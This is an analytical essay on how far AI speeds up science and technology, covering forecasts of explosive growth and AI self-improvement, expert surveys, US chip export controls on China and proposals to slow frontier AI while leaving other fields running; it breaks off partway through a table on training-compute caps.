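AI does better when researchers start from a purpose. Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wanted a battery material that would use less lithium. Their programs narrowed 32 million candidates to 18, and the chemists made one and tested it in a working battery. Turning a working sample into a product can still take years. In 1980, chemists reported the electrode material that made lithium-ion batteries practical, and Sony sold the first such battery in 1991. A manufacturer has to make tonnes of a material cheaply and show that it survives years of use, and AI has so far done little to speed up either.

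### More papers, narrower subjects

Across science as a whole, researchers who use AI publish more. In a study of 41 million papers, published in *Nature* in 2026, Hao, Xu and colleagues also tried to measure the range of subjects this work covers. They placed each paper on a map where similar papers sit close together, then compared how widely equal samples of papers were spread. Papers that used AI were spread 4.6% less widely. Later papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another. The team suggests that AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data.

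A narrowing of 4.6% is small compared with a threefold increase in individual output, so science might still cover more topics overall. Most of the papers also came before modern language models, which seem to have a different effect. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues used traces of AI writing in 2.1 million preprints to estimate when scientists adopted these models. Adopters' output then rose by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background, and they cited a wider range of earlier work.

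Not all of the extra papers are valuable. Elaborate prose used to be a sign of a good paper, but Kusumegi and colleagues found that among AI-assisted papers it had become a sign of a weak one. Reviewers therefore have more submissions to sort and can no longer use elaborate prose as a rough sign of quality.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggested in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that using AI to write more papers might slow science. The number of papers has grown enormously over the past century without a matching increase in discoveries, so they doubt that a shortage of papers is holding science back. They compare using AI to produce more papers to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at the tollbooth. They cite Chu and Evans (2021), who found that in fields with very many new papers, citations go to the same established papers and new ideas rarely break through.

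Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that accurate predictions can hide a bad theory. Astronomers who believed that the Sun went round the Earth could predict the planets' positions quite well by adding more and more small circles to their orbits. With AI, they might have added circles more efficiently and taken longer to give up the theory.

But technology doesn't always depend on understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and biologists use the protein shapes AlphaFold predicts without a complete theory of folding. AI may also make understanding easier. Harvey learned what he did about the multiplication method by questioning Claude, and Jones mentions the view that AI could combine knowledge from more fields than any one person can master. The worry is most convincing where people build on AI output that nobody has checked, and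 least convincing where testing exposes wrong answers, as trials eventually do with bad drugs.

### Comparing the fields

| Field | How researchers check a result | What holds the field back now | Usual time to a technology in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A computer checks the proof in hours or days | Understanding the results and finding uses for them | Short for an attack on encryption, perhaps never for a galactic algorithm |
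| Biology | Experiments on the protein and on living cells | Finding out what proteins do | Months for a research tool, over a decade for a treatment |
| Medicine | Trials in people | Phase 2 and phase 3 trials | About ten years from the first trial |
| Materials | Making and measuring the compound | Making it at all, then making it cheaply | A decade or more |

AI has produced the most in mathematics largely because results there are easy to check, but ease of checking doesn't explain which results people can use. Lean can confirm that an algorithm is correct, but not that it runs fast on a real computer. GNoME's energy calculation can confirm that a crystal would be stable, but not that anyone could make it or would want to. AlphaFold has been more useful than either because its developers could test its predictions against measured protein shapes, which are what biologists wanted to know.

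The fields also depend on different kinds of AI. The mathematical results came from the most advanced general-purpose models, so a slowdown aimed at those models would have delayed the results. AlphaFold and GNoME are specialised programs. DeepMind trained the 2020 version of AlphaFold in about eleven days on 128 processor cores, which is far too little computing to be affected by a limit on the largest training runs. How much such a limit would slow biology and materials science would depend on how much general-purpose models add to programs like these, for instance by planning experiments.

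Long trials would not reduce the harm that a delay in AI does to medicine. A better drug that enters trials a year late reaches patients about a year late, though nobody would notice the loss for a decade.

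## What experts forecast for AI's effect on other technology

Slow experiments, trials and factories have so far limited what AI does for other fields, and forecasters disagree about how long that will last. Some expect AI to take over most kinds of work, including research, and so speed up all technology. Others expect AI companies to automate their own research first, which would put AI far ahead of other technology. Still others expect AI to keep improving quickly but think laws, habits and organisations will determine how soon other technologies benefit.

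### Explosive growth

A society that doubles its output can build twice as many machines, but it doesn't get twice as many people to run them. If AI and robots could do all the work, the society could double its workforce too by building more of them. Twice as many workers and machines would produce twice as much, and having twice as many researchers would also make each worker and machine more productive.

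Suppose the first doubling of such an economy takes 20 years, and each doubling raises productivity by 20% (the numbers are invented). The growth rate then rises by 20% each time, so the second doubling takes 16.7 years and the third takes 13.9. Because the times keep shrinking in the same proportion, even infinitely many doublings would fit into 120 years. Something would obviously stop this first, so the dispute is about what and how soon.

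In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu ask whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, at 30% a year instead of roughly 3%. The economy would then double in less than three years instead of about 23. They add that companies could increase the number of AI workers much faster than any human population has grown, and that automating most jobs within a few years would itself cause a large jump in output.

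Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to the case for explosive growth and find most of them unlikely to be decisive, but four uncertainties keep them from being confident. Governments might forbid much of the automation, though a country that did so would quickly fall behind one growing at 30%. Physical inputs might run short. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries several thousand times as much energy as people use, so no fundamental limit is close, but mines and power lines take years to build. Companies might automate so gradually that growth never jumps. And nobody knows how much superhuman ability would be worth in jobs that people already do well. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if somebody develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

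Both also helped build GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025 to quantify this feedback. In GATE, spending on chips and research determines the amount of effective compute. Some of that compute trains AI, and more training compute lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. The rest runs the AI workers that do those tasks. Their work adds to total output, though it adds less when the remaining human tasks become bottlenecks. People then divide the output between consumption and investment in chips, research and ordinary equipment. More investment in chips and research increases compute the next year, which lets AI do more tasks.

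GATE's results depend on the amount of compute at which AI could do everything, which nobody knows. Under its default settings, companies start using AI for a task as soon as AI can do it, and the best policy is to immediately invest many times more in AI than companies actually do. Either investors are making an enormous mistake or they doubt some of the model's assumptions.

Explosive growth in output would not require equally fast progress in technology. An economy could grow by 30% a year for a while by building more copies of the AI, solar panels and other machines it already had, without necessarily improving them.

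Economists' estimates for total factor productivity, a closer measure of technology, vary widely. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year in the near term, and Anton Korinek, who models an economy where productivity could grow by more than 18% a year. The two economists are answering different questions. Acemoglu starts from the tasks that companies could profitably hand to AI soon, while Korinek assumes that AI can already do nearly everything.

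### AI ahead of everything else

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes how AI progress could accelerate without new chips. If AI learned to do all the work of AI researchers, each software improvement would let the same chips run more of these automated researchers, who would find further improvements. But improvements also get harder to find. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the added researchers more than offset the growing difficulty, and slows if r is below 1.

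Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, which is a fourfold gain each year. To calculate r, we also have to know how fast research effort grew, and this depends on what we count as effort. Tadepalli's figures for staff give two answers, and Epoch AI's figure for training compute gives a third:

staff across the AI sector, growing 23% a year: log 4 / log 1.23 = 6.7

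staff at AI laboratories, growing 140% a year: log 4 / log 2.4 = 1.6

training compute, growing fivefold a year: log 4 / log 5 = 0.86

These estimates are rough, because the figures cover different periods and training compute is only a proxy for the compute used in experiments. But they show why the main objection to Forethought's argument is important. r is well above 1 if AI research depends mostly on having enough researchers, but it may be below 1 if research depends mostly on having enough chips to run experiments. In that case, automated researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results.

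Forethought replies that better software has also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more of them. Jaffe and Sherburn found that AI is also getting better at choosing which experiments to run. But some of the largest past gains in algorithms appeared only at large scale, so small experiments would have missed them.

Tadepalli estimates r separately for efficiency and capability, and shows that both must be above 1. The estimate is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with an uncertainty range of 0.45 to 2.52. The table shows what this range means in the simplest case, where AI does all the research on fixed chips and extra researchers never duplicate each other's work. In that case, each doubling of software quality takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last.

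| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.33 | about 1,800 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 4.1 years |
| 2.52 | 0.66 | 1.4 years |

At the central estimate, progress would hardly accelerate. A self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but the share ranges from 0% in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly to 85% in the fifth where it improves fastest. The model leaves out any shortage of computing for experiments, so 49% is probably too high for a world with a fixed supply of chips, although companies in fact keep buying more.

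METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking for signs of this acceleration. Lorica (2026) summarises the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current speed-up to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

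This is good evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. It is much weaker evidence about r, because a company can progress twice as fast with AI's help and still slow down if it stops adding chips.

Some forecasters nonetheless changed their forecasts a lot, based largely on this one redacted assessment of one company. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that everyone on their team at the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would rather have than the world's best human researchers. Previously even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

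The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, similarly expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues from mathematics, where AI solved famous problems without being able to ask deep questions or invent new theories. Patel thinks this limitation matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so settled conjectures alone are worth little to them, but an AI company wants methods that work and doesn't much care why they do.

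One reader objected that most of the work lies in choosing what to measure, since a model can score well on a bad measure without being more useful. Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The first measure has guided a lot of progress, but success in a small model may not carry over to a large one.

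Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful that software alone can do it. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that within three years AI will improve itself enormously using a fixed pool of chips and data, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the Steam store and steer a robot to fold laundry about as fast as a person. Erdil expects AI to transform the economy, but doubts that software will advance much faster than the chips, robots and data it needs.

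If Kokotajlo and Patel are right, slower progress in chips would slow AI much less once AI research no longer needed more hardware. A general technological slowdown could delay that point, but afterwards it would hold back vaccines and power stations while AI kept improving. Other technology might also speed up soon afterwards, because Patel expects AI to overtake experts in other fields soon after it overtakes AI researchers.

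### Institutions set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a slower effect in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool whose effects arrive as people build products with it, learn to use them and reorganise their work, which usually takes decades. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

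They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes can kill. Their example is Epic's program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave many false alarms. The program used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to make its predictions, so some of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who had spotted the infection first. After failures like this, hospitals have good reason to test even very capable systems for a long time.

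The sepsis program was much simpler than today's models, but Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, defend the same conclusion while expecting AI to keep improving quickly. They call AI transformative but think human and organisational change will still limit the pace. They also criticise people who identify a bottleneck without asking how it could be eased. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, the next question is whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, or whether regulators could work differently. On this view, how much AI helps other technology depends partly on how people choose to deal with bottlenecks.

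They disagree with Patel about AI research itself. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. That counts against the idea that AI can already replace researchers, but less against Patel's argument, because a company can profit from a useful technique even if the paper describing it is poor.

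AI companies could also automate their research quickly even if adoption elsewhere is slow, and AI could then advance far while the rest of the world had barely begun to use it. An AI company doesn't need a regulator's approval to let a model write its code, and its engineers are unusually willing to change how they work.

### What surveys of experts found

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to predict the growth of total factor productivity in the United States. Each person gave one forecast for the future they actually expected and others for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and automated researchers can finish years of research in months or even days. The median forecasts of yearly growth were:

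| Group | Number who answered | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 62 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 42 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters | 35 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| General public | 210 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 2.5% |

Productivity was growing by about 1% a year at the time, so even in the rapid scenario the typical respondent expected technology to improve only about two and a half times as fast by mid-century. The scenario describes what AI can do, not how widely people use it. Economists most often explained their forecasts by noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips. Most of them therefore seem closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than to Patel.

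The groups differed more about total output. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected GDP to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert expected 5.3%. But people disagreed more within each group than between groups, and mostly about how very capable AI would affect the economy rather than how soon it would arrive. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average, so those who did may be unusual.

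Older surveys included more direct questions about technology. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers to imagine machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to estimate how likely it was that technology worldwide would improve dramatically faster as a result, for example ten times as fast. The median answers were 20% within two years of such machines existing and 80% within thirty. The researchers knew a lot about AI, but not necessarily about other fields such as manufacturing or drug trials.

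The Forecasting Research Institute runs the largest current panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts come from industry, universities and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The median expert predicted that AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the median expert also expected that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity or the car.

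LEAP also asked about medicine, and the answers varied widely. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the most optimistic quarter of experts expected drugs discovered by AI to make up at least half of the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10% or less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes forecasts from a later round that rapid AI progress could raise life expectancy by ten years and reduce deaths from certain diseases by more than a million. Such gains would probably require much faster progress in medicine.

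In April and May 2026, LEAP repeated its question about AI's importance in 2040. Experts and superforecasters both gave higher answers than nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

### How far to trust the forecasts

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

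In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical questions. According to the writer Victoria Bazir, the experts put it at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. By the end of November 2026, AI had helped to settle two of the problems, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities had checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by computer. This alone doesn't prove the forecast was bad, since events with a 20% chance do happen, but it fits the pattern that Todd found.

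This record mostly covers forecasts of what AI can do. Few forecasts of how fast AI will improve drugs or batteries have come due, so the record doesn't show that the same people are too cautious about those. A forecaster who was badly wrong about AI's progress in mathematics could still be right that drug trials will take ten years.

The wording of a question can also change what an answer means. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its report of one LEAP question after critics pointed out that the question had asked panellists to predict other people's later judgement. An answer to such a question is not simply the probability of the event. Karger and colleagues also asked respondents which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best match, so the 14% that economists gave to rapid progress is not simply the probability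 of rapid progress.

Forecasts can show what informed people believe and where they disagree, but they are not independent measurements of how strongly AI affects other technology. Many respondents have read the same studies, so averaging more answers won't correct for anything those studies leave out.

### What to watch

The growth of training compute will probably slow in the next few years, as budgets and training times reach their limits. If AI progress keeps accelerating anyway, that would be strong evidence that software can advance faster than hardware. A slowdown in AI progress at about the same time would support Erdil's doubts. METR's assessment would be more informative if METR repeated it at several companies and could publish more of the evidence.

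For other fields, the most useful signs would come from work that AI can't finish on a computer. Drug companies might start getting treatments from first trial to approval in five years instead of ten, or manufacturers might bring new battery materials to market much sooner. Such gains would be evidence of a general acceleration if they appeared in many countries with very different rules, but would support Kapoor and colleagues' view if they appeared only where regulators and companies had changed how they work.

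National productivity figures will be less useful, because total factor productivity growth of 1.5% or 2% a year would fit almost every forecast. But several years above 4% would be hard to reconcile with slow adoption.

If other fields change little over the next two or three years, we still won't know which forecast was right, because Patel, Kokotajlo, Kapoor and Narayanan could all expect drug development to look much the same in 2028. They disagree about whether AI will be doing most AI research by then, so the first evidence favoring one forecast over another is likely to come from inside the AI companies.

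## Attempts and proposals to slow AI without slowing other technology

The American effort to hold back AI in China is the closest thing to an experiment in slowing AI alone. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the rules identify AI chips by their performance. Chinese companies could therefore still buy most of the ordinary chips used in cars and washing machines. If AI needs the best chips more than other industries do, the controls should have slowed Chinese AI with little effect on the rest of Chinese industry.

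### What happened in China

Chinese AI is behind American AI but has kept pace with it. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A steady gap would mean that Chinese AI has improved about as fast as American AI. The gap might have closed without the controls, but nobody can observe that.

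The size of the gap between American and Chinese models depends on the test. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. Three months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, probably China's strongest model at the time. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on cyberattack tasks in tests by the British and American governments, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

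Other Chinese industries did well over the same period. China made more than 70% of the world's electric cars in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* estimates that China now has about half of the world's capacity for making older chips. This fits the idea that a government can restrict AI's inputs without slowing everything else, but these industries also benefited from years of subsidies and a head start.

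Phones were an exception. In 2019 the United States put the phone maker Huawei on its Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. Huawei lost access to Google's services and to the newest chips, and its market share fell. The best phone chips and the best AI chips come from the same factories, so a rule aimed at one can easily affect the other.

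### Ways round the controls

Chinese companies at first used chips that the American rules still allowed. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with the H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay within those limits.

Chinese companies also rented better chips abroad. The controls covered the sale of a chip to China, but not a Chinese company's use of the same chip in a Malaysian data centre. Some companies may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries without the required licences, according to Quartz (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) reports that the White House has said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand.

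Distillation gave them a third route: a developer trains its model on hundreds of thousands or millions of a stronger model's answers, which avoids much of the computing that the stronger model's makers paid for. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that this could undercut the chip controls. But distillation replaces only part of the training, and a company that relies on it will struggle to overtake the models it copies.

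In November 2026 the United States moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote rental of advanced chips. A new rule requires exporters to get a licence to supply such chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre serving Chinese companies on a large scale. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule took effect on 19 November and gives data centres already serving such customers 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

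The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so a Chinese company could rent roughly 760 of them without triggering the rule. If each H100 managed 4 × 10^14 calculations a second in practice, they would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. They would be plenty for a university laboratory or a company that wants to run an existing model for its staff. The rule therefore separates frontier AI from most other uses of computing much more precisely than a ban on selling chips does.

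Losing access to overseas computing may also slow Chinese AI more. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses its overseas computing entirely. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot's progress would slow by at least half. But a company that trains for twice as long may release a better model, and the figure is a forecast from unnamed people.

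Moonshot's rival Z.AI has missed its target of releasing a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. In the meantime it released a model a quarter that size, which it says performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, better design has made up for some of the missing computing power.

### Why the test is imperfect

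The controls were never complete enough to show what a real shortage of chips would do. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The United States also loosened the controls in January 2026, when it began to consider licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The effect of the controls is hard to measure too, because Chinese owners may have become more secretive about their computers. The database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers only 10% to 20% of China's AI computing.

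A bigger problem is that Chinese researchers can read American papers, copy methods that already work and distil American models, so they may need much less computing than the companies that went first. If a treaty slowed every country, nobody would have a leader to copy. The controls may therefore understate how much a worldwide shortage of chips would slow AI.

Controls can also change how much research the affected companies do. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a 2007 American rule that restricted sales to China of 59 types of product with military uses. Officials had planned to restrict 77 and dropped 18 after a review, so the researchers compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The affected firms' research spending rose by 49% and their patent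 applications by 41%. Patents unrelated to the restricted products rose about as much. Among Chinese suppliers of the restricted products, related patents more than quadrupled.

Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, found the reverse for Chinese firms, which produced fewer and less important patents after they were added to the Entity List. The fall came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. This may explain the disagreement, because the 2007 rule took away goods, which firms tried to replace, while the Entity List also broke up research partnerships, which are harder to replace. Other Chinese firms patented less in fields that used the sanctioned firms' technology and slightly more in fields that supplied it.

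Neither study covers AI chips, and more patents do not mean that a firm is better off, since it might be patenting a worse version of something it used to import. Still, both studies found effects well outside the restricted products, so controls on AI's inputs could speed up some neighbouring fields in China, most likely chipmaking. Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026) finds that China's most advanced chipmaking is still held back by the lack of ASML's best machines, while the rest of its chip industry has grown partly in response to the controls.

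Controls could also slow technology in the country that imposes them. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) uses an economic model to argue that American chipmakers cut off from Chinese customers would earn less and so spend less on research. That would hurt every industry that uses chips. But a study described in CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no effect of the recent controls on innovation. The AI boom has also given chipmakers more orders than they can fill.

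### Earlier restraint in biology

Scientists have sometimes stopped one line of research while the field around it carried on. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different species, because the results might spread disease. Researchers met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The pause evidently did not set the field back much, since bacteria were making human insulin by 1978 and American regulators approved it as a drug in 1982.

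Restraint on heritable gene editing has lasted longer. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, making changes they could pass on to their children. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none expressly allowed it.

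Gene editing that patients can't pass on to their children has advanced quickly while editing babies has been forbidden. In 2023 British and American regulators approved a treatment for sickle cell disease that edits a patient's own blood-forming cells. Developing the treatment did not require editing babies, so the ban did little to slow the rest of medicine.

Scientists stopped work towards mirror-image bacteria before anyone had built one. Many of the molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A bacterium built from the opposite forms might escape immune systems and natural predators, which recognise the usual ones. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, some of whom had been working towards such cells, recommended that nobody make them. They did not object to research on single mirror-image molecules, which may make good drugs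 because the body breaks them down slowly.

In each case, researchers could say fairly precisely what they would not make, and the surrounding science did not need it. Both conditions are harder to meet for AI. The ability to do AI research comes gradually with better programming, planning and reasoning, rather than as something a company builds separately, and customers in other fields want those same skills.

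The incentives differ even more. AI companies have enormous investments to recover, whereas no company was losing billions of dollars by leaving mirror bacteria alone. Restraint on gene editing may weaken as investors fund it. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing.

Training a frontier AI model is harder to hide than editing a human embryo, which helps anyone trying to restrain AI. Training takes tens of thousands of scarce chips and as much power as a city, whereas a skilled biologist could edit an embryo in an ordinary fertility laboratory, and nobody else might know until a child was born. But a better training method would be very easy to conceal, since it may be only a few pages of mathematics.

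### What the proposals would stop

Current proposals try to use that advantage in different ways. The narrowest kind of pause would stop companies from training AI to improve AI. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes combining limits on purpose and size. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposes a waiting period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A treaty that caps training compute would apply regardless of purpose.

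| Proposal | What it would stop | What it would leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow pause | Training AI to do AI research, design chips or carry out long strategic plans | Specialised systems for medicine, mathematics and other sciences, and existing assistants |
| Forethought's plan | Training runs outside an international project that are both very large and aimed at automating AI research or at other catastrophic technologies | Smaller runs, and large runs for other purposes |
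| Amodei's wait | Using a much stronger model to build the next one for its first 60 to 90 days | Other uses of the new model, and AI research with older models |
| Compute cap | Every training run above the limit | Smaller runs, and the use of existing models |

Supporters of a narrow pause point out that a model's abilities depend heavily on what its makers train it to do. AI companies now devote much of their data and computing to programming and AI research. If a law stopped this work, they could put the same resources into biology or materials, and other fields might advance faster for a while. They could also stay in business, which would give them less reason to break the law.

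Part of this is optimistic. Companies spend so much on programming and AI research because they expect large returns, and investors might take their money elsewhere rather than pay for a model of battery chemistry. Companies could also argue that training on machine-learning problems makes a model better at biology. That may be true, which would make the rule very hard to apply.

Forethought would make the rule easier to enforce by applying it only to training runs above a high compute threshold, which only a handful of companies reach. Inspectors could work inside those companies and test each model at intervals during training. In the stricter version of the rule, a company would need permission for any run above the threshold. In the looser version, it could train without permission but would break the law if the model made AI research substantially more automated. Forethought compares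 this to fraud, which is illegal even though no law lists every way of committing it.

The plan would also fund AI that helps people cope with rapid change, such as systems for forecasting, policy analysis and negotiating agreements. Governments could offer prizes for these systems or promise in advance to buy them. Forethought acknowledges that outsiders might retrain a permitted model to do forbidden things, and a reader asked how anyone would draw a clear line around AI research. A model that writes excellent software for a hospital can also write it for an AI laboratory.

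A narrow restriction on AI can affect people it was not aimed at. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities at short notice, including those of foreigners working legally in the United States, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). An American chemist who used Fable lost access too.

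### What a waiting period would do

Amodei's wait would leave other fields almost untouched, because it applies only to work on the next model. How much it would slow AI depends on how useful each new model is to AI researchers. Suppose a new model would let them work g times as fast as the old one does. If they have to wait w days to use it, they carry on at the old speed, and the delay comes to

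delay = w × (1 − 1/g)

For example, with a model that makes research 20% faster, researchers would have done 108 days' worth of work at the old speed during a 90-day wait. Without it they do 90 days' worth, and they then need 15 days at the new speed to make up the missing 18.

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
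| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule would therefore do little to slow AI at its present pace, while each model helps only a little to build the next, but it would be a sensible precaution against runaway acceleration if AI began to improve itself rapidly. With a 90-day wait, companies could use one model to help build the next at most about four times a year, however capable the models became. The rule would also have to cover customers, since a rival AI company could otherwise rent the new model and use it straight away.

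Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. It has also delayed training its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Six weeks is about a fifth of the time METR's time horizon takes to double. If competitors don't wait too, the frontier may hardly slow, which is why Amodei wants a law.

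The speed limit is one of five principles that Amodei proposes, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The others include risk assessments and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. Some people who would like AI to slow down still distrust this kind of regulation. They expect that many lawyers and compliance officers would delay safety research at least as much as everything else, so the extra time would be of little use.

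### Caps on training compute

A cap on training compute is simpler to state than a ban on particular abilities, because inspectors don't have to judge what a model is for. It would also slow AI predictably at first. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms still improved threefold a year, AI would progress at about 41% of its present pace, which is the share of progress that algorithms contribute now.

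The main objection is that a fixed cap becomes less effective over time. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, at a cost of $100 million, and a treaty forbids runs of that size. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the same model will need 27 times less computing in three years, or about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which the treaty allows. If chips also become 1.49 times cheaper each year, the cost will fall by a factor of 27 × 3.3, or about 90. The last column of the table assumes H100 chips at the same practical speed as before.

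| Years from now | Training compute needed | Cost | H100 chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $100 million | 29,000 |
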